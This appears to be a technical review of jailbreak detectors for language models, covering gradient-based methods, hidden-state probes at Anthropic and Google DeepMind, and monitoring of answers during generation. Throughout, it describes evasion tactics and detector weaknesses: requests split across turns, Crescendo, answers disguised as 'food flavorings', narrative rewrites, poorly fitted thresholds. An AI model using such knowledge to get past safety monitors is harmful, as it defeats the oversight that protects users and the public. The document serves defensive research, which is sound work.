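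Gradient Cuff refused 80% of Base64 prompts sent to Llama-2, compared with 4% for Llama Guard. This is weak evidence that Llama-2 could decode prompts that Llama Guard could not, because the phrase list used to detect refusals can't distinguish a refusal from an apology for not understanding the code.

### GradSafe: comparing gradients for the answer "Sure"

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) also uses a gradient, but computes it exactly and with respect to the model's weights rather than the prompt's embeddings. It pairs a prompt with the answer "Sure" and computes the loss, the negative log probability the model gives to that answer. The gradient of the loss shows how to change each weight to make "Sure" more likely.

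Xie and colleagues conjecture that, for a harmful prompt, this change would disrupt the model's safety training. If so, very different harmful requests should push some of the same weights in the same direction. There is no similar reason to expect this from harmless requests, such as those for a cake recipe and a pet story.

To compare gradients, the method uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The procedure has four steps:

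1. Pair two unsafe and two safe reference prompts with "Sure" and compute the gradients. The unsafe prompts were a request for fake news and a role-play demanding an "unhinged" answer. The safe ones asked for cake instructions and a story about pets.
2. Cut the gradient of each weight matrix into rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices for Llama-2-7B. For each slice, average the gradients of the two unsafe prompts to form the reference.
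3. Keep the slices on which the unsafe prompts are much more similar to the reference than the safe prompts are. The required gap was 1, and about 12% of rows and 4% of columns passed.
4. Pair each new prompt with "Sure", compute its gradient and average its similarity to the reference over the kept slices. Flag the prompt if the average exceeds 0.25.

Since similarity cannot exceed 1, a gap above 1 means that the safe prompts pushed the kept slices in the opposite direction on average. Without selecting slices this way, the method's area under the precision-recall curve on ToxicChat, one of the two test sets, fell from 0.755 to 0.633. This area is roughly the precision averaged over all detection rates, and random guessing would score about the share of unsafe prompts in the data.

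ToxicChat contains real user prompts to a chatbot, 7% of them unsafe in the test set. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, many of which only sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe counterparts. The comparison included Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned from the same Llama-2-7B on about 10,000 examples. It also included two models that answered only "safe" or "unsafe", so they gave no scores for computing the area under the curve.

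| Detector | ToxicChat, area | ToxicChat, F1 | XSTest, area | XSTest, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradSafe on Llama-2 | 0.755 | 0.707 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.517 | 0.889 | 0.819 |
| Llama-2, asked directly | – | 0.373 | – | 0.672 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | – | 0.604 | – | 0.921 |

GradSafe and the direct question use the same Llama-2 weights but give very different results. On ToxicChat, Llama-2 caught more unsafe prompts when asked directly (82% against 67%), but only 24% of its flags were correct, compared with 75% for GradSafe. On XSTest, the direct question led it to label about three quarters of the safe prompts unsafe. At least for this old model and this short question, gradients were far better than direct answers at distinguishing dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous.

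Xie and colleagues used only four reference prompts, and they checked how much the choice matters. With two unsafe prompts drawn at random from a pool of ten, the area under the curve on XSTest averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042, compared with 0.932 when all ten were used. Changing the safe prompts made almost no difference. A defender with labelled data can also train a simple classifier on the slice similarities, which raised the area on ToxicChat to 0.816.

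The GradSafe paper uses "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, which makes its results look more relevant to jailbreaks than they are. XSTest consists of plainly worded questions, and only part of ToxicChat consists of jailbreaks. High scores on these datasets mainly show that GradSafe detects harmful requests when users state them openly.

### Adding a second answer: gradient-controlled decoding

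GradSafe flagged a question about whittling a knife but missed a similarly worded one about whittling a knife to kill someone, according to *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026). The paper's method, developed at Amazon, computes one gradient for "Sure" and another for "Sorry", and flags a prompt only if both are similar enough to their references. It uses ten safe and ten unsafe reference prompts. Earlier results suggested that a refusal could work as the answer paired with the prompt. Xie and colleagues got an area under the curve of 0.914 on XSTest with "I'm sorry", compared with 0.936 for "Sure" and 0.687 for the neutral word "I".

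The other change is that, after a flag, the program writes the first words of a refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't", and the model continues from there. This guarantees the opening words whatever the sampling settings, but doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer will be a refusal.

Chiniya and colleagues report 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe. That holds on XSTest, where wrongly flagged prompts fell from 32 to 15 of the 250 safe ones, but missed harmful prompts rose from 10 to 18 of 200. (The paper reports false positive rates of 7.1% and 3.3% as shares of all 450 prompts; as shares of the safe prompts, they are 12.8% and 6%.) On ToxicChat, by contrast, wrongly flagged prompts rose from about 79 to 129 of the 4,717 safe ones, while the share of harmful prompts missed fell from 34% to 27%.

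If everything else stays the same, adding a second condition can't increase the number of flags. The rise in false positives on ToxicChat must therefore come from different thresholds or references, and some of the improvement on XSTest may too. The paper shows different best thresholds for the two test sets. If Chiniya and colleagues chose these thresholds using the test sets, the results are somewhat optimistic for a service that has to fix its thresholds in advance.

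The dual-answer detector also ran on newer small models. On Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, it missed 7.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts and flagged 29 of the 250 safe ones, which is close to GradSafe's original result on Llama-2. Some errors had little to do with danger. On Llama-2, for example, both detectors flagged a prompt from a user who wanted to ask a roommate to move out without hurting their feelings. Chiniya and colleagues suggest adding such prompts to the safe references, but Xie and colleagues found that the safe references hardly matter, which gives some reason to doubt that this would help much.

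*Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) ignores the sign of the gradient similarity so that more weights can contribute to the score. It reports better results than existing methods on ToxicChat and XSTest.

### Independent tests

GradSafe did worse when other researchers tested it on actual jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues ran nine attacks on Llama-3-8B. GradSafe let 64% of the jailbreaks through, compared with 27% for Gradient Cuff. On one set of the jailbreaks, harmful requests in Bengali, GradSafe let 92% through. Llama-3 refused many of the jailbreaks by itself, so the average attack success rate was only 23.7% with no guardrail. GradSafe added almost nothing to the model's own refusals, lowering the rate to 22.4%, while Gradient Cuff lowered it to 14.8%.

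A poorly fitting threshold may explain part of this. Similarity scores differ greatly in scale between models. The original threshold on Llama-2 was 0.25, while a later study of conversations used about 0.02 on Llama-3.1. A detector using the old threshold on a newer model could miss most attacks even if it ranked prompts well. *SelfGrader* found a false positive rate under 1% for GradSafe on Llama-3-8B, which fits this explanation.

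Gradient Cuff has the opposite problem of flagging too many harmless requests. Wang and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 8.3% of AlpacaEval instructions, the highest rate of any guardrail in their comparison. *SelfGrader* reported 24% for the same instructions and model, and 51% for a set of programming tasks. Even the lowest of these rates would bother users, and the large gap between the two AlpacaEval results suggests that the detector is sensitive to details of the set-up.

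On Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, Gradient Cuff flagged no attacks and no harmless prompts, although the model almost never gave a harmful answer. The most likely explanation is that Gradient Cuff identifies refusals by matching a list of phrases. If the model declined in other words, or if its reasoning filled the sampled text before any refusal appeared, the detector would count zero refusals and measure no change after a nudge. It could also miss refusals from a model that politely redirects users instead of apologising. A trained judge could replace the list, but it would have to read up to 110 answers per prompt.

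### Cost

Hu and colleagues reduced the delay by generating many answers in parallel. On Vicuna, the average time still rose from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds, and peak memory rose from 26 to 42 gigabytes. *SelfGrader* measured a delay of about 40 seconds on Llama-3-8B, which took less than one second on its own, and 74 seconds on Qwen3.5-9B. A chat service could hardly make every user wait that long, but it could reserve the method for prompts that a faster check flags.

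GradSafe generates no text, but it has to run a backward pass through the whole model. This pass needs a lot of memory because it produces a gradient for every weight. *SelfGrader* measured 3.2 seconds and about 50 gigabytes of extra memory on Llama-3-8B, and GradSafe ran out of memory on the other three models in that comparison. Serving software also doesn't normally keep the data that a backward pass requires.

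Chiniya and colleagues report much smaller delays, between 13 and 18 milliseconds before the first token. These figures are hard to reconcile with the method. The detector needs a gradient for each of two answers, and a backward pass normally takes longer than the forward pass, which already took most of 80 to 100 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues' first-token confidence needs no backward pass.

### Dependence on refusal training

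Both signals require a model that has already learned to refuse. On XSTest, GradSafe's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.936 with the chat version of Llama-2 and 0.574 with the base version, which had no safety training. Random guessing would score 0.44. Gradient Cuff also depends on refusals because it works by counting them. These methods can catch some unsafe prompts where safety fine-tuning narrowly fails, but they are a poor choice for a model without that training.

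The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. The two original papers mainly used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Later tests added newer models, but none close in size or ability to the current leading systems, which take far more computation to sample and may refuse more firmly. Informed attackers can weaken Gradient Cuff, in some cases severely. The published tests of GradSafe and its successors provide little evidence about attackers who optimise against the gradient score.

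### Jailbreaks spread over a conversation

An attacker can also divide a harmful request among several messages. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta et al. (2026) tested GradSafe on 537 jailbreak conversations of this kind, all written by people and targeting Llama-3.1-8B. Their detector scores groups of consecutive user messages and takes the highest score in the conversation. One of the paper's co-authors, Minghong Fang, also co-authored the original GradSafe paper.

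With groups of three messages, the detector separated the attacks from 183 synthetic harmless chats with an AUC of 0.98. It separated them from 2,000 real conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, with an AUC of 0.76. The threshold that had worked on the synthetic chats flagged 91% of the real ones. Sheta and Masoudi found jailbreak templates in some of the WildChat conversations, so a few of these flags were arguably correct, but not nearly enough to change the conclusion.

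Detection was worse when all the user's messages were scored as one text (AUC 0.74) than when each message was scored separately (AUC 0.81), probably because the gradients of the harmless messages pull the total away from the unsafe reference. Even the best setting caught only 51% of attacks at a 10% false positive rate.

The detector failed against Crescendo, an automated attack that begins with innocent questions and gradually narrows the topic. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the AUC was 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for groups of three, where the attacks usually looked safer than ordinary chats. The harmful material appeared in the model's answers, which were not part of the detector's input. On Qwen2.5-7B, even the human-written attacks were nearly indistinguishable from ordinary conversations, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.59. Scoring all the messages together worked best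 there, the reverse of the result on Llama, so a defender cannot assume that the signal or the best way to score it will carry over to another model.

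## Training a probe on hidden states

Gradient Cuff and GradSafe score only the user's input, so both can miss an attack whose harmful material appears in the model's answers. A probe can also score the answers, because it runs on hidden states and can give a new score at every token as the model writes. Running it requires no backward pass or sampled refusals. But a probe is a small classifier that has to be trained on labelled examples, whereas some other methods interpret hidden states without training.

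### From labelled exchanges to a score for each token

The defender first collects prompts, with or without the model's answers, and labels them harmful or harmless. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes at Anthropic on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about making biological weapons. Some prompts used jailbreak templates, other languages or ciphers so that the probes would also learn to recognise disguised requests.

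The defender then runs the target model over every exchange and records its hidden states. At a given layer, the hidden state for token t is a vector hₜ of several thousand numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

zₜ = w · hₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and zₜ is the logit, the score before it is converted to a probability. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The logit would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability would be about 82%.

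Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss. This loss is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The target model's weights stay fixed, so a defender can retrain the probe without changing how the model answers.

The choice of layer sometimes matters little. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) trained probes on GPT-2's hidden state at the last token to tell toxic online comments from others, using 2,000 examples. On 300 held-out comments, the AUC was 0.82 at the first layer and 0.84 to 0.85 at four later ones. These differences are too small to identify a best layer. But openly rude comments are easy to detect, and a probe for disguised requests may gain from combining layers. Jiao, Liu and colleagues argue in *LLM Safety From Within* that guard models which use only the last layer miss safety-relevant features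 in the others.

The defender also has to choose which token positions the probe reads. It can use one fixed position, such as the end of the prompt, or average the hidden states of all tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried appending a question about whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and probing the last token of that question. This encourages the model to gather the relevant information in one place, but adds tokens for the model to process. To monitor an answer in progress, the probe has to run on every token.

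### Why a probe can detect harm when the model complies

A probe helps against jailbreaks only if the hidden states still indicate harm when the model goes on to comply. The most direct evidence comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025). It compares hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn.

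They first located two clusters, one of harmful instructions that the model refused and one of harmless instructions that it accepted. Harmful instructions that the model accepted tended to lie closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the instruction, but they lay closer to the accepted cluster at the end of the prompt. The hidden state just after the user's words therefore mostly reflected harmfulness, while the one just before the answer mostly reflected whether the model was about to refuse. *HARC* extracts its harmfulness and refusal directions at these same positions.

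Zhao and colleagues also used steering to test the difference between harmfulness and refusal. They added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No", although it made the model refuse harmless instructions without the added question.

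The refusal signal was weak overall on jailbreaks, and the harmfulness signal stayed strong for only some kinds of jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on the harmfulness signal and tested it on Qwen2 with prompts that try to persuade the model to comply. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The harmfulness signal barely changed when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

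*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each token. At every layer, the change in hidden states that accompanied refusal had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction. The harm signal peaked at layer 9, while the refusal change kept growing into the late layers. Even at the peak, harmful and harmless prompts differed by only 0.95 standard deviations along the harm direction. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75, so this direction alone would make a poor detector.

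Low cosine similarity is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Intervening on the model is more informative. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the refusal direction from the open model OLMo-3-7B. The refusal rate on the test prompts fell from 25% to zero, but a probe for moral content was still 100% accurate, and the model's moral judgments hardly changed.

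In the same model, refusal depended on a signal of harm, so the two are connected though distinct. A jailbreak may work by breaking that connection. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusals seemed to draw on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. Because the pattern varies between models, a defender can't assume that a harm signal will survive jailbreaks on a particular model without testing it there.

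If the model refuses every harmful example in the training set and answers every harmless one, the probe may learn to detect refusal instead of harmfulness. It would then miss successful jailbreaks, which are the cases where the defender needs it. The training set should therefore include jailbreaks that worked, labelled harmful, and innocent requests that the model wrongly refused, labelled harmless.

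### Training on whole exchanges at Anthropic

Anthropic first guarded its models with Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models trained on examples that Claude models generated from a "constitution" of written rules about allowed and forbidden content. One classifier checked the prompt, and another checked the answer without seeing the prompt. According to Anthropic, this cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computation.

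*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to evade these classifiers. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces scattered across a long prompt, or have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". A disguised answer looks harmless without the prompt, so the new system scores each part of the answer together with everything before it. A probe does this without extra work because the target's hidden state at each token already depends on all the earlier tokens.

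In the main experiments, the probe joined the hidden states from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector and applied the logistic formula to it. The training labels were probabilities of harm from a classifier fine-tuned from the same model. A quarter of the available exchanges was enough to train the probe.

Each exchange had only one label, although it could contain thousands of tokens. An exchange might begin with ordinary chemistry and turn to weapons after 500 tokens. It would be labelled harmful, but its first 500 tokens could just as well begin a harmless exchange. Ordinary training would penalize low scores on such tokens in harmful exchanges and high scores on them in harmless ones. Their scores would drift towards 50%, making them useless to a detector that has to act during the answer.

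Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. First, they averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/16) · (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)

With no labels for individual tokens, a probe could easily give a very high score to an odd token that is common in harmful exchanges. Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have −2. The 8 alone would mean a probability of harm above 99.9%. Averaging all 16 logits gives about −1.4, or 20%, so the score becomes high only when the logits are high over a run of tokens. In use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which is a weighted average of the newest logit and the previous average, so it has to store only one number.

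The other change gives more weight to the tokens where the probe most confidently predicts harm:

L = Σ vₜ · CE(y, pₜ), with vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, y is the label of the exchange, and pₜ is now the probability computed from z̄ₜ. Both sums run over the exchange's tokens from the sixteenth onwards. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

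If three tokens have smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. When the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is only 0.06, while an unweighted average would be 2.7, mostly from the two low scores. The probe can therefore leave the harmless opening at a low score. When the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.0, compared with 1.0 unweighted. This heavier penalty makes sense because one confident false alarm is enough to block the rest of an answer.

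The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it most. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked better than averaging over much shorter or longer windows. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used hidden states from all layers, and more succeeded when it used only half or a quarter of the layers.

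The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and beat another about a third that size. However, it flagged more harmless science requests than the external classifiers. This difference can be missed when the methods are compared at the same false alarm rate on general chat, and the extra false alarms would mainly affect chemists and biologists. The comparison also used a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show how well the probe would work against people trying to evade it.

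### The cascade guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5

A probe and an external classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ranked jailbreak attempts by how high each detector scored them for suspicion. The two external classifiers' rankings were more similar to each other than the probe's ranking was to the Haiku-based classifier's, even though the detectors were trained on the same data. Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier gave the lowest attack success rate of any combination, and equal weights were close to the best.

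The final system uses this in a cascade. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks every exchange during generation. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the combined logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the classifier can outweigh a moderately high probe score. The model's own hidden states determine which exchanges reach the second stage, but that stage relies partly on an outside signal, because a separate language model supplies almost half of the weight in the final score.

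Anthropic ran the system on real traffic during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Blocking everything the probe escalated would have affected roughly 110 times as many exchanges as the full system flagged.

People paid to find jailbreaks also attacked this system and three earlier designs. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer having at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

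| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

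Adding the probe clearly reduces computation, but whether it improves robustness is less certain. If the system with the probe were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two classifiers, we would expect about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would see one or none nearly half the time. Encouragingly, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that worked on all eight questions, in more than 1,700 hours of attempts. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade.

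Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals for its probe-based cascade, but this is relative to the 0.38% rate published for its original classifiers. The cascade refused slightly more traffic than the two designs just before it.

Anthropic argues that internal states are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. A year earlier, however, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at the company warned that probes might hold up worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model under attack. They also warned that in a cascade, an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the stronger second one. The red-teaming supports the more optimistic view for attackers who can only send prompts, but it provides little evidence about open models, where an attacker can compute gradients through the probe.

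### What a probe costs to run

For each token, a probe does one multiplication and one addition for every number in the hidden states it uses. A probe that uses L layers with d numbers each therefore needs 2Ld operations. A language model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, because it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition.

Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma 3 models to compare the computation a probe and a classifier need. By their figures, the 27-billion-parameter version has 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, so a probe on all layers would need about 377,000 operations per token. A 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

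However, these dimensions are wrong. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), written for Google, lists 62 layers with 5,376 numbers each. The 46-layer figure matches the older Gemma 2 27B, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. With the correct dimensions, the probe needs 2 × 62 × 5,376, or about 667,000 operations. The classifier needs about 12,000 times as many, rather than 21,000, so the conclusion still holds. The probe adds about 0.001% to the arithmetic of the 27-billion-parameter model.

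When the first stage of a cascade is a probe, nearly all the compute goes to the second stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the total compute as that of the first stage plus f times that of the second, where f is the fraction of traffic passed on. In Anthropic's cascade of two classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the larger second one, which handled about 10% of traffic. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on all traffic. With a probe that uses almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the total is about 0.055, or one eighth of the two-classifier total, which agrees with the reduction that Anthropic reports.

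### Long prompts and other shifts in the Gemini probes

Anthropic cut off exchanges at 20,000 tokens when it tested its probe. Google's Gemini models accept about a million, and probes trained on short prompts can fail badly on prompts of that length. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because a request to exploit a software flaw can closely resemble a request to find and fix one.

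The probes scored prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using hidden states from a layer halfway through the model. The training set had only 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. The designs differ mainly in how they turn the scores of individual tokens into one score for the prompt:

- A mean probe averages the scores of all tokens.
- A moving-average probe computes a running average along the prompt and takes its highest value.
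- An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. It first passes each hidden state through a small neural network to get a vector yⱼ, then computes Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ), where q sets the weights and v sets the scores. Several such units, or heads, run side by side, and the probe adds their results.
- A MultiMax probe takes the highest v·yⱼ in the prompt for each head and adds these maxima.
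- A rolling attention probe takes the attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest window.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose 50 harmful tokens each score 10 and the other 900,000 tokens, all harmless code, each score −1. The mean is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. Using the maximum score avoids this problem, but longer prompts give harmless text more chances to score high by accident.

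The table shows the results on the test sets. The narrative jailbreaks are attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story or scenario. In the last row, Gemini 2.5 Flash itself classified the prompts after receiving written instructions.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Narrative jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
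| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

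The moving-average probe caught almost all long attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The rolling attention probe was a much better compromise, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the hidden states of million-token prompts don't fit in the training hardware's memory.

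AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at taking maxima over tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one that scored best on validation data, but this helped much less than choosing a better design.

These remedies largely solve the problem of length, but not that of disguise. The selected probe missed 42% of the narrative jailbreaks, each of which was made in a single rewriting step. The weighted error makes this easy to overlook because it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That suits a service where attacks are rare, but it means a detector can have a low error and still miss many jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success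 of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The paper also presents a cascade that differs from Anthropic's. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes only the uncertain cases to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. (The paper gives the share of prompts passed on as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.) The wide error bars make the gain in accuracy uncertain, but not the saving in cost. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

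### Running a probe inside a serving engine

A probe reads hidden states, which serving software normally discards. Research tools can record them, but usually for one experiment at a time, while a live service handles many users at once. Khatri's open-source library Undercurrent connects probes to vLLM, a widely used engine for serving open models.

To use the hardware efficiently, vLLM combines tokens from many requests into one batch and changes the mix at every step. The hidden states at each layer form a table with one row per token. In one step, the first 300 rows might come from one user's long prompt and the next row from the response to another user. In the next step, those rows can belong to other requests. Undercurrent uses vLLM's schedule to work out which request and token position each row belongs to. An error in this mapping could block one user because of another user's prompt.

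Software can also easily record the wrong numbers. In Llama-type models, vLLM postpones one of the additions that produce a layer's hidden state, so software that takes the first available output gets an incomplete sum. The probe would still produce scores, but they would be meaningless. Undercurrent performs the missing addition, and Khatri checked that the result matched the hidden states from a second library to within 0.1%.

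The operator then chooses whether generation should wait for the probe. An inline probe runs before the next token and can stop the answer. If it is too slow or crashes, the operator's settings determine whether the answer continues (failing open) or stops (failing closed). Failing closed is safer, but a faulty probe can interrupt harmless answers. An asynchronous probe reads hidden states from a queue while the model keeps writing. In a test with a deliberately slow probe, generation ran at normal speed when the queue could drop hidden states, but the probe missed about half of them. When the queue kept them all, the typical time to finish an answer doubled from about 3 to 6 seconds.

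Even an inline probe can't stop vLLM instantly. The engine finishes the current step before it cancels a request, so at least one more token usually appears. If the engine has to wait for a slow probe, every request in the batch waits too.

The overhead measurements come from GPT-2 on a laptop processor, where eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of the time the model took. The model runs much faster on a graphics processor, so the probes and the copying of hidden states would take up a larger share of the time there, but Khatri has not measured this. The vLLM connection is still experimental. It supports one release series of the engine, has passed tests only with the model on a single worker, and requires the operator to turn off an optimisation that speeds up generation.

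While developing Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could create effective jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. They recommend testing the whole path from the user's request to the blocked answer in every environment where the model runs.

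## Monitoring the answer while it is generated

An attacker controls every word of a jailbreak prompt and can disguise it as a story, a puzzle or a piece of code. The answer is harder to disguise because it has to contain the harmful information to be useful. For example, a prompt about an old soldier teaching a recruit may mention no materials or quantities, but an answer that helps someone build a bomb has to include them.

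*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference in the hidden states of several open models. At the end of the prompt, the states for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for harmless prompts. As the model wrote its answer, the jailbreak states moved towards those for openly harmful requests. The shift happened almost at once on Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B, which has stronger safety training.

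A single check can therefore come too early, but it can also come too late, because harmless text may follow the harmful passage and weaken the signal. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated checks help. Their method, SafeProbing, is based on the observation that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after harmful text. At each check, the program appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the unfinished answer and computes the average surprisal of the words "illegal and unethical". If the average is below 2 nats per token (a probability above about 14% per token), the program replaces the answer with a refusal.

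The table shows the share of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B that failed. AutoDAN-Turbo searches automatically for jailbreak strategies, ReNeLLM nests the request inside a harmless-looking task, and DRA has the model reconstruct a disguised request.

| Attack | No defence | One check at the end | Checks at 5% of tokens | Checks at 20% of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.7% | 28.8% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
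| ReNeLLM | 20.4% | 33.1% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| DRA | 5.6% | 61.5% | 93.3% | 95.6% |

On Mistral-7B, a single check at the end stopped 87% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks and repeated checks stopped 99%, so the benefit of repeated checks depends on the model. Some of that benefit comes from having more chances to flag an answer. With a fixed threshold, extra checks can only add flags, including false ones, and this comparison did not include harmless prompts. With checks at 20% of tokens, SafeProbing wrongly refused 18 of the harmless XSTest prompts on Qwen. These results used a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model for the checks. With the original weights, the average share of attacks stopped across the three attack types fell only from 93% to 90%, and wrong refusals rose to 23.

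### TrajGuard: following the answer's hidden states

TrajGuard scores every token, like the streaming probes at Anthropic, but compares hidden states with two reference regions instead of training a classifier. It works in five steps:

1. Run the target model on 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions, and record the hidden states at eight layers. Compress each state to 64 numbers that preserve most of the variation. For each group and layer, compute the centre and the spread in each direction.
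2. At every new token, measure the distance from the current state to the harmless centre, d_B, and to the harmful centre, d_M. These are Mahalanobis distances, which count a step for less in directions where the group itself varies widely. The token's risk is r = d_B − d_M, which is positive when the state is nearer the harmful centre.
3. Average the risk over the latest eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. Add this average, r̄ₜ, to a running score: pₜ = 0.8 · pₜ₋₁ + 0.2 · r̄ₜ.
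4. Pause generation if the score stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row. The threshold is the 99.5th percentile of scores on harmless text.
5. Give the prompt and the unfinished answer to a judge, which replies "SAFE" or "UNSAFE". In the main tests, the judge was the target model itself. An unsafe verdict ends the answer. A safe verdict resets the score to zero, and the model continues.

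Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the averaged risk jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. The running score goes through 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59, 0.67 and 0.74, so the judge is called at the sixth token.

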